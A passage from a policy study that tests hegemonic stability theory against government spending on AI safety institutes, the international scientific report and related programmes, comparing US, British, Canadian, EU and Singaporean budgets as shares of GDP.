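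The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. As summit host, Britain commissioned the report and provided its secretariat through the UK institute, according to a letter to Parliament from Technology Secretary Peter Kyle (2025).

Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the secretariat recruited writers, organized a panel of advisers nominated by the participating countries, collected their comments and coordinated the edits. The rules covered how to settle disagreements and gave the copyright to the British Crown, but included no request for other governments to share the cost.

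Britain also paid Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio led. DSIT's contract notice, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), lists a value of £200,000 (about $260,000) for a project that included an interim and a final version of the report. DSIT awarded the contract without competition, on the grounds that only Mila could do the work. It signed the contract in August 2024, three months after the interim version came out, so the contract may not include everything Britain had spent by then.

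About 100 experts contributed to the final report of January 2025. Split equally, the £200,000 would have come to £2,000 each, so most of their time was probably unpaid or paid for by their universities or other employers. Governments that nominated advisers also gave some of their officials' time, though reading drafts and attending a few meetings takes much less work than running the project.

Britain planned to pay Mila £720,000 for the next edition. According to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025), Mila would find, employ and pay the technical writers, designers, proofreaders and other staff. A November 2025 update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), listed eight secretariat staff at the UK institute and five at Mila.

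The contracts do not include the British staff's salaries. If all eight worked full time and each cost £80,000 a year, including pension and overheads, they would cost £640,000 a year. If the secretariat was the same size in 2024, Britain would have spent about £840,000 that year, including the first contract, on a report any government can read for free. That would be 3% of what Bletchley cost.

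The United States could have afforded to pay for the report. On the same assumptions, it would have cost about $1.1 million, or 11% of the American institute's yearly ceiling. Lack of money therefore does not fully explain why Britain paid for it, and the project's origin at a British summit probably matters more. A second report would have added little once the first was under way, which makes the report close to what Hirshleifer calls a best-shot good. America's failure to pay for a rival report is therefore poor evidence that it was unwilling to lead.

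The rules suggest that Britain did not plan to share the cost. The evidence would be stronger if Britain had sought partners to share it and Washington had refused. The UK government also commissioned the 2026 edition, and its institute still housed the secretariat, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). The United States declined to back that edition.

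### The $11 million pledge

The Network announced its largest research commitment at San Francisco. Governments and private donors would put "more than $11 million" into reducing the risks of synthetic content, meaning text, images, sound and video made by AI. The Network was particularly worried about fraud, impersonation and sexual images of children or of people who had not consented. NIST listed the commitments:

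| Donor | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, through USAID | $3.8 million | Fiscal 2025 | Building capacity for safe AI in countries that receive American aid, including some research on synthetic content |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year | Four years | Detecting synthetic content and reducing its risks |
| Australia, through its science agency CSIRO | A$2.2 million ($1.42 million) a year | No end date given | Identifying and reducing the risks of synthetic content |
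| Knight Foundation | $3 million | Not stated | Scholarship that follows the Network's research agenda |
| AI Safety Fund | $1 million | Not stated | Safeguards in the design, use and evaluation of AI |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 | 2025 | Support for the research agenda |

The commitments add up to $11.27 million if South Korea and Australia are each counted for one year, which is presumably how officials arrived at the total. On that basis the United States was the largest donor, with 34% of the total. But South Korea had promised $7.2 million over four years. If all of that is counted, the total is $16.67 million, South Korea is the largest donor and the American share falls to 23%.

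Private donors accounted for $4.25 million, or 38% of the one-year total. AI companies helped pay for part of this through the AI Safety Fund, a joint project of leading developers and philanthropies.

The American contribution also had the broadest purpose. USAID, the agency that ran most American foreign aid, intended its $3.8 million to strengthen "capacity building, research, and deployment" of safe and responsible AI overseas. This included work on synthetic content, but USAID did not say how much. It might have used the money to train officials in Kenya, for example, which would have helped Kenya but done little for the Network's research. The Korean and Australian pledges were smaller per year but went entirely to work on synthetic content.

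The $3.8 million was probably not new money from Congress. The fact sheet says USAID was "designating" it, which suggests the agency was assigning funds it already expected to have. Congress also had not yet passed a fiscal 2025 budget that could include a new sum for the Network, since the fiscal year was less than two months old and the government was running on a stopgap law. The money may still have been new to AI if USAID had planned to use it for something else.

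It is unclear how much of the $3.8 million USAID ever spent. President Trump ordered a pause in foreign aid in January 2025, and USAID closed as an independent operation that July. The $3.8 million is therefore best treated as a promise, and its share of the pledge as the largest share the United States could have contributed.

Seven of the ten members, including Britain, were not on the list of donors, but this does not show that they were free riding. The month before, Britain had opened applications for its own systemic AI safety grants, worth £8.5 million, or about as much as the whole one-year pledge. The donors had not created a common fund. South Korea would spend its money through its own institute's program and Australia through CSIRO, so some of these sums could also appear in national budgets, and adding them to those budgets would count them twice.

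### Other international bodies

Joint work on AI outside the institutes and their network also needed money. The UN Secretary-General set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023. The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments founded in 2020, relied on expert centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo to carry out its projects, so the United States did not have the costs of hosting one.

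Without the donor lists, it is unclear whether the United States gave money to GPAI or the UN panel. The country belonged to GPAI, and Americans sat on the UN panel in a personal capacity, but neither fact shows that the government contributed money.

These bodies also took up staff time. CSIS pointed out that the UN, GPAI, the G7, the OECD and others all drew on the same small group of officials who knew about AI safety. An institute with 20 to 30 people might find it harder to spare a specialist for another meeting than to pay for the flight.

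### How the Network ran without a budget

The Network had no common budget or secretariat. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written just before the San Francisco meeting, described it as more a gathering of separate bodies than an organization. Each national government paid for its own people's work. Staff at the American and British institutes organized meetings and circulated information, with help from bodies such as the State Department. The UK institute, which had the most resources, played a "central supporting role" across projects.

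This arrangement was cheap and quick to set up, but it made the Network depend on a few busy teams. If one of them lost staff or a government lost interest, nobody else was required to take over the work. Members with little money also had to find their own way to take part.

Adan and colleagues therefore proposed a small secretariat. The countries with the most developed institutes, probably the United States and Britain, would hold permanent positions, and one to three other members would rotate through the remaining positions. Joint funding could pay for the secretariat, more ambitious working groups, and the participation of members that could not otherwise afford it. Contributions would be voluntary at first. Companies and foundations might sponsor particular projects, though the Network would then need stronger transparency rules.

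Later, the Network could set required contributions by a formula based on factors such as GDP. If the formula used only 2024 GDP, the United States would pay a little under half the total and Britain about 6%, counting France as part of the EU. For a secretariat costing $2 million a year, the United States would pay roughly $900,000, Britain about $120,000 and Kenya less than $5,000.

That would have been a much larger share than the United States paid for the summits or the scientific report. It would also have made free riding harder, as agreed percentages did for NATO's infrastructure. But the American institute would have struggled to promise $900,000 every year because its own funding was so uncertain.

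CSIS wanted members' influence over the Network to grow with the time, money and expertise they put in, and told the United States to commit enough resources to "deserve to lead" rather than insist on leading. A government that paid more would then get and keep a larger say in the Network's methods. The weakness is that members such as Kenya would have little influence, even though the Network had said it valued a range of languages and cultures.

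The members had adopted neither plan by the end of 2024. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The announcement did not mention a budget, so Britain probably pays for the coordination through its institute's staff, while each member pays for its own work.

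The members have kept costs down by meeting alongside events that many of their experts would attend anyway. They met alongside a research conference in San Diego in 2025 and planned to meet again at India's AI summit in February 2026, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by the UK institute, AISI. Later that year they met in Seoul, alongside another research conference.

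The Network's members have also divided up the writing. Britain led the work on the Network's first guide to best practice, and the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes each wrote a paper on a different open question, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide draws on earlier guidance from NIST, so American work still supports the Network, which Britain coordinates.

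## American contributions outside the institute's budget

The $10 million ceiling applied to one small part of NIST, so it arguably understates what the country contributed. Nuclear experts at the Energy Department also tested AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, paid for work on AI safety. American companies spent their own money on AI safety and let the British institute test their models. Biden's executive order required some of them to report to the government. If all of this counts, the United States may have contributed more than any other country.

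### What should count

To count in a comparison between countries, a contribution should meet four conditions. The government must have borne the cost, by spending money or giving up revenue. The money must have been available in 2023 or 2024, which excludes requests that Congress did not grant. It must have paid for finding or reducing the risks of advanced AI, not for building or using AI. Other countries must have been able to benefit, since the theory is about shared goods.

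Budgets rarely separate safety from other work on AI. *AI Provisions in Biden's FY 2025 Budget Proposal* (2024), a summary by the law firm Mintz, sorted the AI items in the president's request into research and development, managing risks and abuses, and hiring people who understand AI. Only the risk category is close to what the AI safety institutes did, and it also included issues that agencies had worked on for years, such as algorithmic discrimination.

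The same conditions for counting work have to apply to America's partners. British intelligence and defence bodies may well have tested AI models too, at a cost that does not appear in the UK institute's budget. Adding secret or scattered work only to the American total would bias the comparison in America's favour.

### The Energy Department's AI money

For fiscal 2025 the Biden administration requested $455 million for AI at the Energy Department, more than nine times the increase it wanted for NIST. The White House said part of this was for safety, including tools to check whether a model could produce output that posed a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. Kraprayoon and colleagues, who reprinted the White House's description, argued that the department could build tests that other agencies could not, because it understands nuclear hazards and is used to handling highly classified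 information.

Most of the money was for purposes other than AI safety. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024) describes the $455 million as support for advancing AI and building models for science, energy and national security, and mentions the safety of AI systems only as one part of that work. Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024) quotes a consultant who called the department's AI plans arguably the Biden administration's most important AI initiative yet, but the plans were mainly about using the department's supercomputers and laboratories to make advances with AI. In joint testimony, Granholm and Hruby (2024), the energy secretary and the head of the department's nuclear security agency, presented AI as a way to "increase our efficiency and innovation".

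The $455 million was also only a request. Congress kept nearly all energy accounts at their fiscal 2024 levels in fiscal 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development*. Yet the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* gives $769 million as the amount enacted for AI in fiscal 2025, 69% more than the department had requested. Congress is unlikely to have been that generous in a stopgap law. The department was probably counting differently, since the later figure covers all its AI development and even the cost of buying commercial AI tools:

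| Part of the department | AI funding, fiscal 2025, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Science | 274.0 | 36% |
| Nuclear weapons | 118.3 | 15% |
| Advanced energy research agency (ARPA-E) | 117.5 | 15% |
| Manufacturing, transport and renewable energy | 109.7 | 14% |
| Nuclear nonproliferation | 47.9 | 6% |
| Cybersecurity and energy emergencies | 33.5 | 4% |
| Everything else | 68.1 | 9% |

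The nonproliferation and cybersecurity lines are the closest to AI safety. They come to $81.4 million, about a tenth of the $769 million total, and both include other work. The cybersecurity office, for instance, worked against hostile uses of AI but also used AI to make the energy supply more secure. The rest of the total went to work such as particle physics, weapons design and finding geothermal energy, so the full amount can't reasonably be counted as AI safety spending.

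The department also later planned to spend far more on developing AI than on guarding against its misuse. For fiscal 2027 it requested $1.97 billion for AI under the same definition, two and a half times the 2025 figure, including $1.2 billion for a new office of AI and quantum computing. It requested only 9% more than in 2025 for AI in nonproliferation.

### How much went on nuclear tests of AI

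The best candidate for inclusion is red teaming by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains America's nuclear weapons and works to stop others from getting them. In Senate testimony, Hruby and Adams (2024) listed red teaming AI models for proliferation risks among the work NNSA had under way in May 2024, so NNSA must have started with money it already had.

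It is unclear how much the Department of Energy spent on AI safety. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to require safe AI, put the department's request for this work at $37 million in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). The group said the money would pay for assessing how people might misuse AI and for technical assessments of large language models. In its *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024), the department promised to develop red teaming for "a wide range of open-source and industry" AI systems. But it listed this as one task within a counterterrorism and counterproliferation program, for which it requested $512.3 million. Most of that program covers work such as finding and disabling nuclear devices.

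The department wanted $72.3 million more for the program than it had received in fiscal 2023. The advocacy group's $37 million would be about half of that increase. That share is plausible for a new activity but hard to confirm.

It is even less certain that NNSA received the $37 million. *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Nikitin, 2024), a congressional research report updated in 2025, gives the enacted total for the wider nonproliferation account as $2.396 billion in fiscal 2025. That was about $69 million less than the department had requested and about $185 million less than the year before. NNSA may have protected its AI tests and cut something else, but the $37 million should not be counted as money received.

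The $47.9 million for AI in nonproliferation is a better guide to spending on the tests because it is an enacted figure. It is a rough upper limit, since the same line also covers the use of AI to detect foreign nuclear programs. But it is for fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024, so most of the spending would have come after the San Francisco meeting. The fiscal 2024 figure, from when the tests were getting started, could have been quite different.

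Foreign partners probably benefited mostly through the models themselves. If NNSA finds that a model provides too much information about weapons and the company fixes it, people are safer in every country where the company sells that model. In 2025, Anthropic, which had worked with NNSA since 2024, announced that the two had built a filter to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other AI companies. Such protection is a public good, and the United States paid for at least part of it.

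The test questions are harder to share, because a good list of questions about building a nuclear weapon is itself dangerous. The United States could share some of them with the United Kingdom, its closest nuclear partner, but could hardly share them with Kenya. Most members of the International Network therefore benefited only from a safer product.

### University research and work under the executive order

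The administration requested $10.2 billion for NSF in fiscal 2025, including $2 billion for research in priority fields such as AI, according to the National Law Review's *Biden Budget Proposal Advances AI Priorities*. Another $30 million was for a pilot program to give researchers access to computing power and data. None of these sums was specifically for safety, so counting them as safety spending would be a mistake, as it would be with the Energy Department's budget. FedScoop reported that the fiscal 2024 bills, passed the week before the request, had also cut NSF's funding, though the agency had important tasks under Biden's order.

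NSF had one program that clearly fits. In October 2023 it announced $10.9 million in grants for research on making machine learning systems safe, slightly more than NIST could spend on the US institute in a year. The researchers could publish their results, so partner countries could use them without a treaty or a meeting.

There are reasons to count less than the full $10.9 million. Some of it was private money from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, and university grants usually last several years. Spread over three years, the total would be $3.6 million a year. Some of the research was also about systems such as self-driving vehicles, though methods developed for them may help with more general models.

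The executive order gave tasks to dozens of other federal bodies, and the administration requested $300 million in mandatory funding to help them. This money would not have depended on the yearly appropriations bills, but it still needed a law, which Congress does not appear to have passed. The Center for AI Policy also welcomed a request for $32 million to recruit AI specialists across the government. Many of those recruits would have helped agencies use AI, which is worthwhile but does little for safety abroad.

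According to Akin Gump's *President Biden Unveils Key AI Priorities in FY 2025 Budget Request* (2024), agencies can start planning a budget 18 months before the fiscal year begins. For fiscal 2025, that was spring 2023, about half a year before Biden signed the executive order on AI. Some of the money agencies requested to carry out the order may therefore have been for work they had already planned.

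American agencies did much of the work with staff they already employed, and some of it directly helped other countries. In November 2023 the American and British cybersecurity agencies published guidelines for developing AI systems securely, and agencies in 18 countries endorsed them. Britain led the project. The American share should count in principle, but it consisted of some officials' working time, and there is no reliable way to separate that time from the rest of their jobs.

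### Do companies and foundations count?

Private American spending on AI safety was almost certainly larger than the US institute's budget. The writer Stephen McAleese used Open Philanthropy's published grants to estimate that it spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, between four and five times the institute's yearly ceiling. The AI Safety Fund started in October 2023 with more than $10 million for outside researchers. Its later $1 million for the Network's research pledge is probably already included in that total.

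The companies' internal spending is harder to estimate because they did not publish safety budgets. Estimates usually multiply a guess at the number of safety researchers by the cost of each. If the leading American companies together employed 200 researchers at $500,000 each, they spent $100 million a year on staff. With half as many researchers, they spent $50 million. Computing power could have cost as much again.

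Announcements are a less reliable record of contributions than accounts. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year later, and one of the team's leaders said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power.

Much of a company's safety research also improves its products. For example, Christiano's method of training models on human feedback makes them less likely to produce harmful answers and more useful to customers. An accountant could reasonably record spending on it as either safety or product development.

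The more serious problem is that private companies spent this money. Hegemonic stability theory is about what a state pays, and the NATO study left out what arms manufacturers invested in better weapons. If private spending counts for AI, the United States comes first largely because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft are based there, and it would have come first even if Congress and the White House had done nothing.

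A government that persuades its companies to pay for safety arguably leads as much as one that taxes them and funds the work itself. American tax law also encourages donations and corporate research, so the Treasury bears part of the cost in lost revenue.

Private spending shows the government's commitment only where the government caused it. In July 2023, the White House got leading companies to promise that outsiders would test their models before release. Some of the later testing may have happened because of that promise, but the companies were already testing models and wanted to be seen doing so. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety for years before Washington took much interest. Tax relief is a public cost, though nobody can say how much of it went to AI safety. Private spending therefore belongs in a description of what Americans did, but not in a test of what the American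 state was willing to pay.

### Who got Britain access to the models

The UK institute could not have done much of its work without American companies, which built most of the models it wanted to test. It seems natural to count their cooperation as an American contribution, though the British government made the first arrangement. In June 2023, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The White House announced its own agreement with companies on testing a month later, and the US institute followed almost five months after Sunak's announcement.

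At first, the British institute helped the American one. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it had given Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the British institute for testing before release, and that the British institute had shared its results with the US institute under the two countries' memorandum. The US institute announced its own agreement with Anthropic only in August.

Washington later made it easier for the British institute to get access to American companies' models. It signed the memorandum and planned to work with the institute when giving companies feedback on their models. Both governments were involved by the time of the joint tests that autumn. The Biden administration encouraged American companies to show unreleased models to a foreign government, when a hostile administration could have pressed them not to.

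Allowing this cooperation was a small contribution compared with arranging it. The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate; for example, some developers thought highly of the British institute's work. Google DeepMind's cooperation is harder to count as American, because the company has an American owner but is headquartered in London.

Access to an unreleased model has no market price. The company provides computing power and engineers' time, and it risks information leaks. Britain could not buy this access from anyone else, so it may be worth far more to Britain than it costs the company. However the access is valued, the US government did not pay for it.

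### Duties, diplomacy and export controls

The executive order required companies to tell the government when they were training very large models, how they were protecting them, and what their safety tests had found. Complying took staff time and may have made some companies more careful. A government can contribute by regulating as well as by spending, and it suffers politically if its companies object. Users abroad also benefit if a company finds a danger because it knew it had to report its tests.

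The executive order's reporting duty belongs in this account as a policy, without a dollar figure. Companies sent their reports to Washington, and partners had no general right to see them. The duty applied only to models trained with more computing power than almost any in use at the time, so few companies had much to report. It lasted less than 15 months before Trump revoked the order. If time spent complying with regulation counted as a contribution, the EU could also claim credit for every hour American companies spend complying with its AI Act, which would make it a large contributor at American expense.

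Diplomats' time was also a public cost. American diplomats led the negotiations for the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, adopted by consensus in March 2024, and State Department staff helped organize the San Francisco meeting. If this work took the equivalent of 20 full-time officials, it would have cost about $3.5 million a year at the rate NIST used in its plans. That is a third of the institute's ceiling, so the omission matters. But other governments also sent negotiators to these meetings, and much of the work concerned sharing AI's benefits or protecting national interests rather than testing models.

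Export controls are the most doubtful contribution. The administration requested $223 million for the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces limits on selling advanced AI chips to China. Kraprayoon and colleagues listed the request among their three main budget items for responsible AI, and warned that smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips a year past an underfunded bureau. Keeping dangerous technology from a rival arguably protects America's allies too.

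The bureau's main purpose, however, is American national security. The $223 million was also a request, and it covered the whole bureau, which controls many products besides AI chips. Some allies also bear costs when Washington asks them to restrict their companies' sales. The request includes a plan to work more closely with partners on export controls, but that is a different kind of cooperation from finding out whether a model is safe. The bureau's work on the reporting duty is closer to AI safety, though it would be a tiny part of the total.

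The two remaining federal items that can fairly be added to the $10 million are the $47.9 million for AI in nonproliferation and the $3.6 million a year for the NSF grants. Counting both in full gives a maximum of about $62 million for fiscal 2025. The real figure is probably much lower, since some of the $47.9 million was for detecting foreign weapons programs and some of the NSF program's money was private.

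| Contribution | Known figure | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| NNSA tests of AI models | At most about $47.9 million in fiscal 2025 | Add, as an upper limit |
| NSF safety grants | $10.9 million over several years | Add the federal part, spread over the life of the grants |
| Other Energy Department AI work | $455 million requested; $769 million enacted under a broader definition | Leave out, apart from the NNSA tests |
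| AI hiring and mandatory funding | $32 million and $300 million requested | Leave out |
| Export controls | $223 million requested | Leave out |
| Company and foundation spending | About $46 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023; company totals unknown | Leave out of the government's share |
| British access to American models | No price | Cannot be measured; London arranged it first |
| Reporting duties on companies | No figure | Cannot be measured |
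| Diplomacy and other agencies' staff time | No figure | Should count, but cannot be measured |

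## Testing the predictions against the figures

Britain spent about $17 a year on its AI safety institute for every million dollars of national income, and the United States spent at most 34 cents. The British figure remains higher under any plausible exchange rate or division of the British money between years. It is harder to judge whether the smaller members were free riding, because several had no separate budget for this work.

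### The burden ratio

The burden ratios here use GDP for 2024. The American figure was $29,298 billion, according to FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, a series published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If NIST used the full $10 million that Congress allowed, the American ratio was:

$10,000,000 ÷ 29,298,013 = $0.34

The most likely period for Britain's £100 million is two years, which makes £50 million a year, or $64 million at $1.28 to the pound. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for United Kingdom* puts the British economy at $3,686 billion, so the British ratio was:

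$64,000,000 ÷ 3,686,033 = $17.36

The exchange rate makes little difference. The pound averaged $1.26 in February 2024 (Federal Reserve, 2025) and $1.32 in September (Federal Reserve, 2024), which would give ratios of $17.13 and $17.93. Trading Economics' *United Kingdom* quotes a World Bank GDP figure of £2,851 billion, which gives £17.54 per million pounds of GDP without any currency conversion.

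Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, or C$10 million a year. That was $7.3 million a year at the 2024 average rate in the Federal Reserve's *Foreign Exchange Rates* (2025). It comes to $3.25 per $1 million of GDP, using the figure in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for Canada*.

The periods covered by the EU AI Office's €46.5 million and Singapore's S$50 million are not known, so the table spreads both over an assumed five years to match Canada. The GDP figures come from FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for the European Union* and *Gross Domestic Product for Singapore*.

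| Member | Budget used | $ million a year | GDP in 2024, $ billion | Burden ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million over two years | 64.0 | 3,686 | $17.36 |
| Singapore | S$50 million over five years (assumed) | 7.5 | 547 | $13.63 |
| Canada | C$50 million over five years | 7.3 | 2,244 | $3.25 |
| European Union | €46.5 million over five years (assumed) | 10.1 | 19,497 | $0.52 |
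| United States | $10 million ceiling for one year | 10.0 | 29,298 | $0.34 |

Singapore's figure is the least reliable, because the Centre for Future Generations could not establish how much of the 2022 money was left. But Singapore's economy is so small that $187,000 a year, roughly the cost of one researcher, would have matched the American ratio, and it almost certainly spent more.

The EU may have roughly matched the American ratio, which would have required $6.7 million a year. CSIS expected the AI Office's safety unit to have 50 people, who would have cost about $8.6 million at NIST's planned rate for salaries and benefits, but the unit was still hiring in 2024.

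The United States, Britain and Canada have the most comparable figures. The United States had 83% of the three countries' combined GDP but accounted for only 12% of their combined spending on institutes. Britain had 10% of the GDP and 79% of the spending. This is the reverse of what Olson and Zeckhauser found for NATO's military budgets.

### Other ways to count the money

The British ratio depends on how long the £100 million lasted, and the American ratio depends on which funding is attributed to the institute. That funding could be the $10 million ceiling, the $35 million that NIST counted as its base for all AI work, or the $82.7 million it would have had if Congress had granted its request. The table shows how many times larger the British ratio was in each case.

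| Period of the British £100 million | US at $10 million | US at $35 million | US at $82.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 102 | 29 | 12 |
| Two years | 51 | 15 | 6 |
| Seven years, to 2030 | 15 | 4 | 1.8 |

Britain's ratio is higher than the American one in every case, even in the bottom right corner, which assumes that Britain spends its budget implausibly slowly and counts American money that Congress never provided. Canada's ratio also stays above the American one, at $3.25 against $2.82 for the full $82.7 million. Only the EU falls behind the United States, on the five-year assumption and with all of NIST's AI work counted.

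The British figure may be too high, because the taskforce also did other work and ministers never said how much of the £100 million was for safety. But the safety share would have to be less than 2%, or under £1 million a year, to bring Britain down to the American ratio. The institute's 30 or more technical staff alone would have cost more than that.

Congress's refusal accounts for most of the gap in dollars but very little of it relative to GDP. Britain spent about $54 million a year more than the American ceiling, and the administration had asked for an increase of $47.7 million. If Congress had granted the whole increase and NIST had given all of it to the institute on top of the $10 million, the American ratio would have risen to $1.97, closing about a tenth of the gap with Britain.

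The request compares better with spending by the other members as a group. Their economies, including Britain's and Canada's, totaled roughly $34 trillion. If only Britain and Canada spent anything, the group's ratio was about $2.10, only slightly above the $1.97 the United States could have reached with the request. Counting EU and Singaporean spending would raise the group's ratio, but the request would still have brought the United States much closer to its partners' average.

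To match the British ratio, the United States would have had to spend about $509 million a year. That is well over half of what NIST's laboratories received in fiscal 2024, so NIST could not have covered it by reprogramming existing funds. A new body with 20 or 30 staff would also have struggled to spend that much sensibly. Matching Canada would have taken $95 million, still more than NIST had sought for all its AI work.

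Congress made the American contribution small, but even the administration's full request would have left it well below Britain's in proportion to the economy.

### Verdicts on the four predictions

The prediction that the United States would spend the most is wrong, with high confidence for spending on the institutes and lower confidence for government spending as a whole. Including other agencies, the United States spent at most about $62 million, almost as much as Britain's $64 million, which excludes any British spending outside the institute.

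The prediction that the United States would bear a larger share of the cost than its share of income also fails, again with high confidence. Even the $62 million maximum gives a burden ratio of $2.10, which is an eighth of Britain's and less than Canada's.

The United States does not seem to have filled gaps that others left, though the evidence here is weaker. Britain's known payments for the Bletchley summit and the first scientific report came to almost $36 million, more than nine times the $3.8 million USAID pledged at San Francisco. But the United States hosted the Network's first meeting, and the USAID money was meant for poorer countries. No partner is known to have asked Washington to cover a shortfall and been refused. Confidence that this prediction fails is therefore moderate.

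The evidence for the prediction that smaller states would hold back is mixed, and confidence in this assessment is low. Britain clearly did not hold back, although Hamada's model implied that a country of its relative size would. Canada also paid a larger share of its income than the United States did.

For the five members in the first table, the rank correlation between the size of the economy and the burden ratio is −0.70. Olson and Zeckhauser found a correlation of +0.49 for NATO. But with only five cases, about 12% of random orderings would produce a correlation at least as negative as −0.70. Two of the five ratios also use a guessed period.

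The five are also a biased sample, because a country that spent nothing on an institute has no budget to report. Some of the Network's other five members may have been free riding. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that it is rational for smaller jurisdictions to adopt only soft rules or do nothing, because they have to follow rules that others make. That argument is about regulation, but it could apply equally to paying for tests.

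It is also impossible to tell whether partners would have cut back if American spending had grown, because it didn't grow.

### The theory in recent work on AI

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that research on the subject had mostly been descriptive, and proposed explanations based on power, interests and ideas as the next step.

 

Later work has taken up parts of hegemonic stability theory, usually without budgets.

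*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) warned that AI safety might be underfunded by default because it is a public good, and proposed an international research project to which many countries would contribute. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) spells out the free-rider problem: each actor gains when others invest in safety and would rather they paid. It adds that long-term cooperation becomes nearly impossible when one administration negotiates safety standards and the next abandons them. The American record supports that worry, but in Britain, Labour kept funding an institute that a Conservative government had created.

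An INSEAD Knowledge commentary on the AI race raises the "Kindleberger trap", in which a superpower stops providing public goods and the rising power does not take over. The history of the AI safety institutes doesn't fit this well, because Britain, a mid-sized power, was already putting money in before the United States had any contribution to withdraw.

The study closest to this question is Fang and Zhang's *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (2025), which examines American and Chinese AI policy documents from 2016 to 2025. They criticize work on hegemonic leadership for concentrating on what a country can do and neglecting its relations with others. In their terms, a country is "leading" if its technology is ahead, but it exercises leadership only if it sets rules and standards that others accept. They illustrate this with athletics, where Usain Bolt was the world's fastest sprinter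 but his competitors did not regard him as their leader, while Sebastian Coe, a former champion, became a leader when he ran the sport's governing body.

Fang and Zhang find that the United States sought leadership through ethical frameworks, international initiatives and measures against competitors, while China relied more on infrastructure and standards. They expect leadership to depend on which country can attract and keep followers. If so, a state could lead on a small budget, and the burden ratio would not show it. But policy documents mostly record what governments wanted to do, so they are weak evidence that anyone followed.

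Other scholars doubt that one state will organize the field. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects several overlapping institutions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that only a few states take part continuously in the most important collaborations, which leaves out many parts of the world. Together, these papers suggest that there will be many institutions that depend on the same few governments, much as the Network does.

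### Which rival account fits better

Snidal argues that a few mid-sized states can supply a public good together. The figures partly support this, since the largest economy did not have to pay most, and South Korea, Australia and Singapore all contributed to joint work. But Britain supplied nearly four-fifths of the money in the three-country comparison and paid most of the known cost of joint work, which looks more like one mid-sized state paying with some help than a group sharing the cost.

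The United States' position in 2024 fits the idea of a leader that gains influence cheaply. It launched and chaired a ten-member Network whose later work drew on American guidance, while funding for its own institute was capped at $10 million a year. By Fang and Zhang's definition, this was at least the beginning of leadership.

Gilpin's version of that idea also requires weaker states to pay under pressure. There is no sign that they did, and Britain committed its money half a year before the US institute existed. US influence also didn't last long, since Britain was coordinating the Network by the end of 2025.

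The pattern of spending most closely fits Hirshleifer's best-shot goods, which depend on the best single effort. Britain moved first and remained the main funder, and a richer ally had little to gain by matching it. The small American budget also fits, since a government needs some experts of its own to understand and check an ally's results.

The best-shot account is weaker on motives. The Biden administration requested $47.7 million more for NIST's AI program, which it probably would not have done if it had thought British work was enough. Congress refused, but probably for domestic reasons, not out of confidence in Britain. The two institutes also tested the same subjects separately, which suggests that both saw value in a second effort. The account is better than its rivals at describing who paid, but American domestic politics explains the size of the American budget at least as well.

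### Objections to the test

Two years is a short time to test a theory about eras, and a new institute may need several budgets to reach its proper size. Adding a third year changes the result little. Even if CAISI got the full $55 million ceiling for all of NIST's AI work in fiscal 2026, that would be $1.88 per million dollars of 2024 GDP, compared with about $23 for Britain's £66 million in 2025–26. The gap narrowed from a factor of about 50 to about 12, partly because the American figure covers more. The results can show that the United States did not pay like a hegemon at the start, but not what it would do over 20 years.

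The small number of cases is a more serious problem. Britain provides most of the contrast, and one politician may explain much of what Britain did. The Centre for Future Generations attributes the institute's speed to Rishi Sunak's strong support. If a less interested prime minister had been in office in 2023, the United States might have been the largest funder, and the theory would have appeared to pass its easiest test. Canada makes the result less dependent on Sunak, but two countries are still a small sample.

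Budgets also measure effort rather than results. In autumn 2024 the American and British institutes had fairly similar numbers of staff despite the difference in money, and a small team can write guidance that everyone uses. This objection would be decisive if the question were which institute did better work, but it matters less here because hegemonic stability theory is about who bears the cost.

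The United States may not have been a hegemon in this field. It had a little under half of the Network's combined GDP, whereas in 1960 it had 63% of NATO's income. China, the other major AI power, was outside the Network. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, argues that neither country can fully address AI's risks alone. If so, a group without China could supply only part of any world order for AI.

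But none of the other nine members seems a better candidate. Chatham House puts reported private AI investment in the United States at $110 billion and says that the United States and China together outspend the rest of the world. The companies whose models the institutes most wanted to test were also mostly American. If the theory does not apply to the United States here, it probably does not apply to AI safety among these countries.

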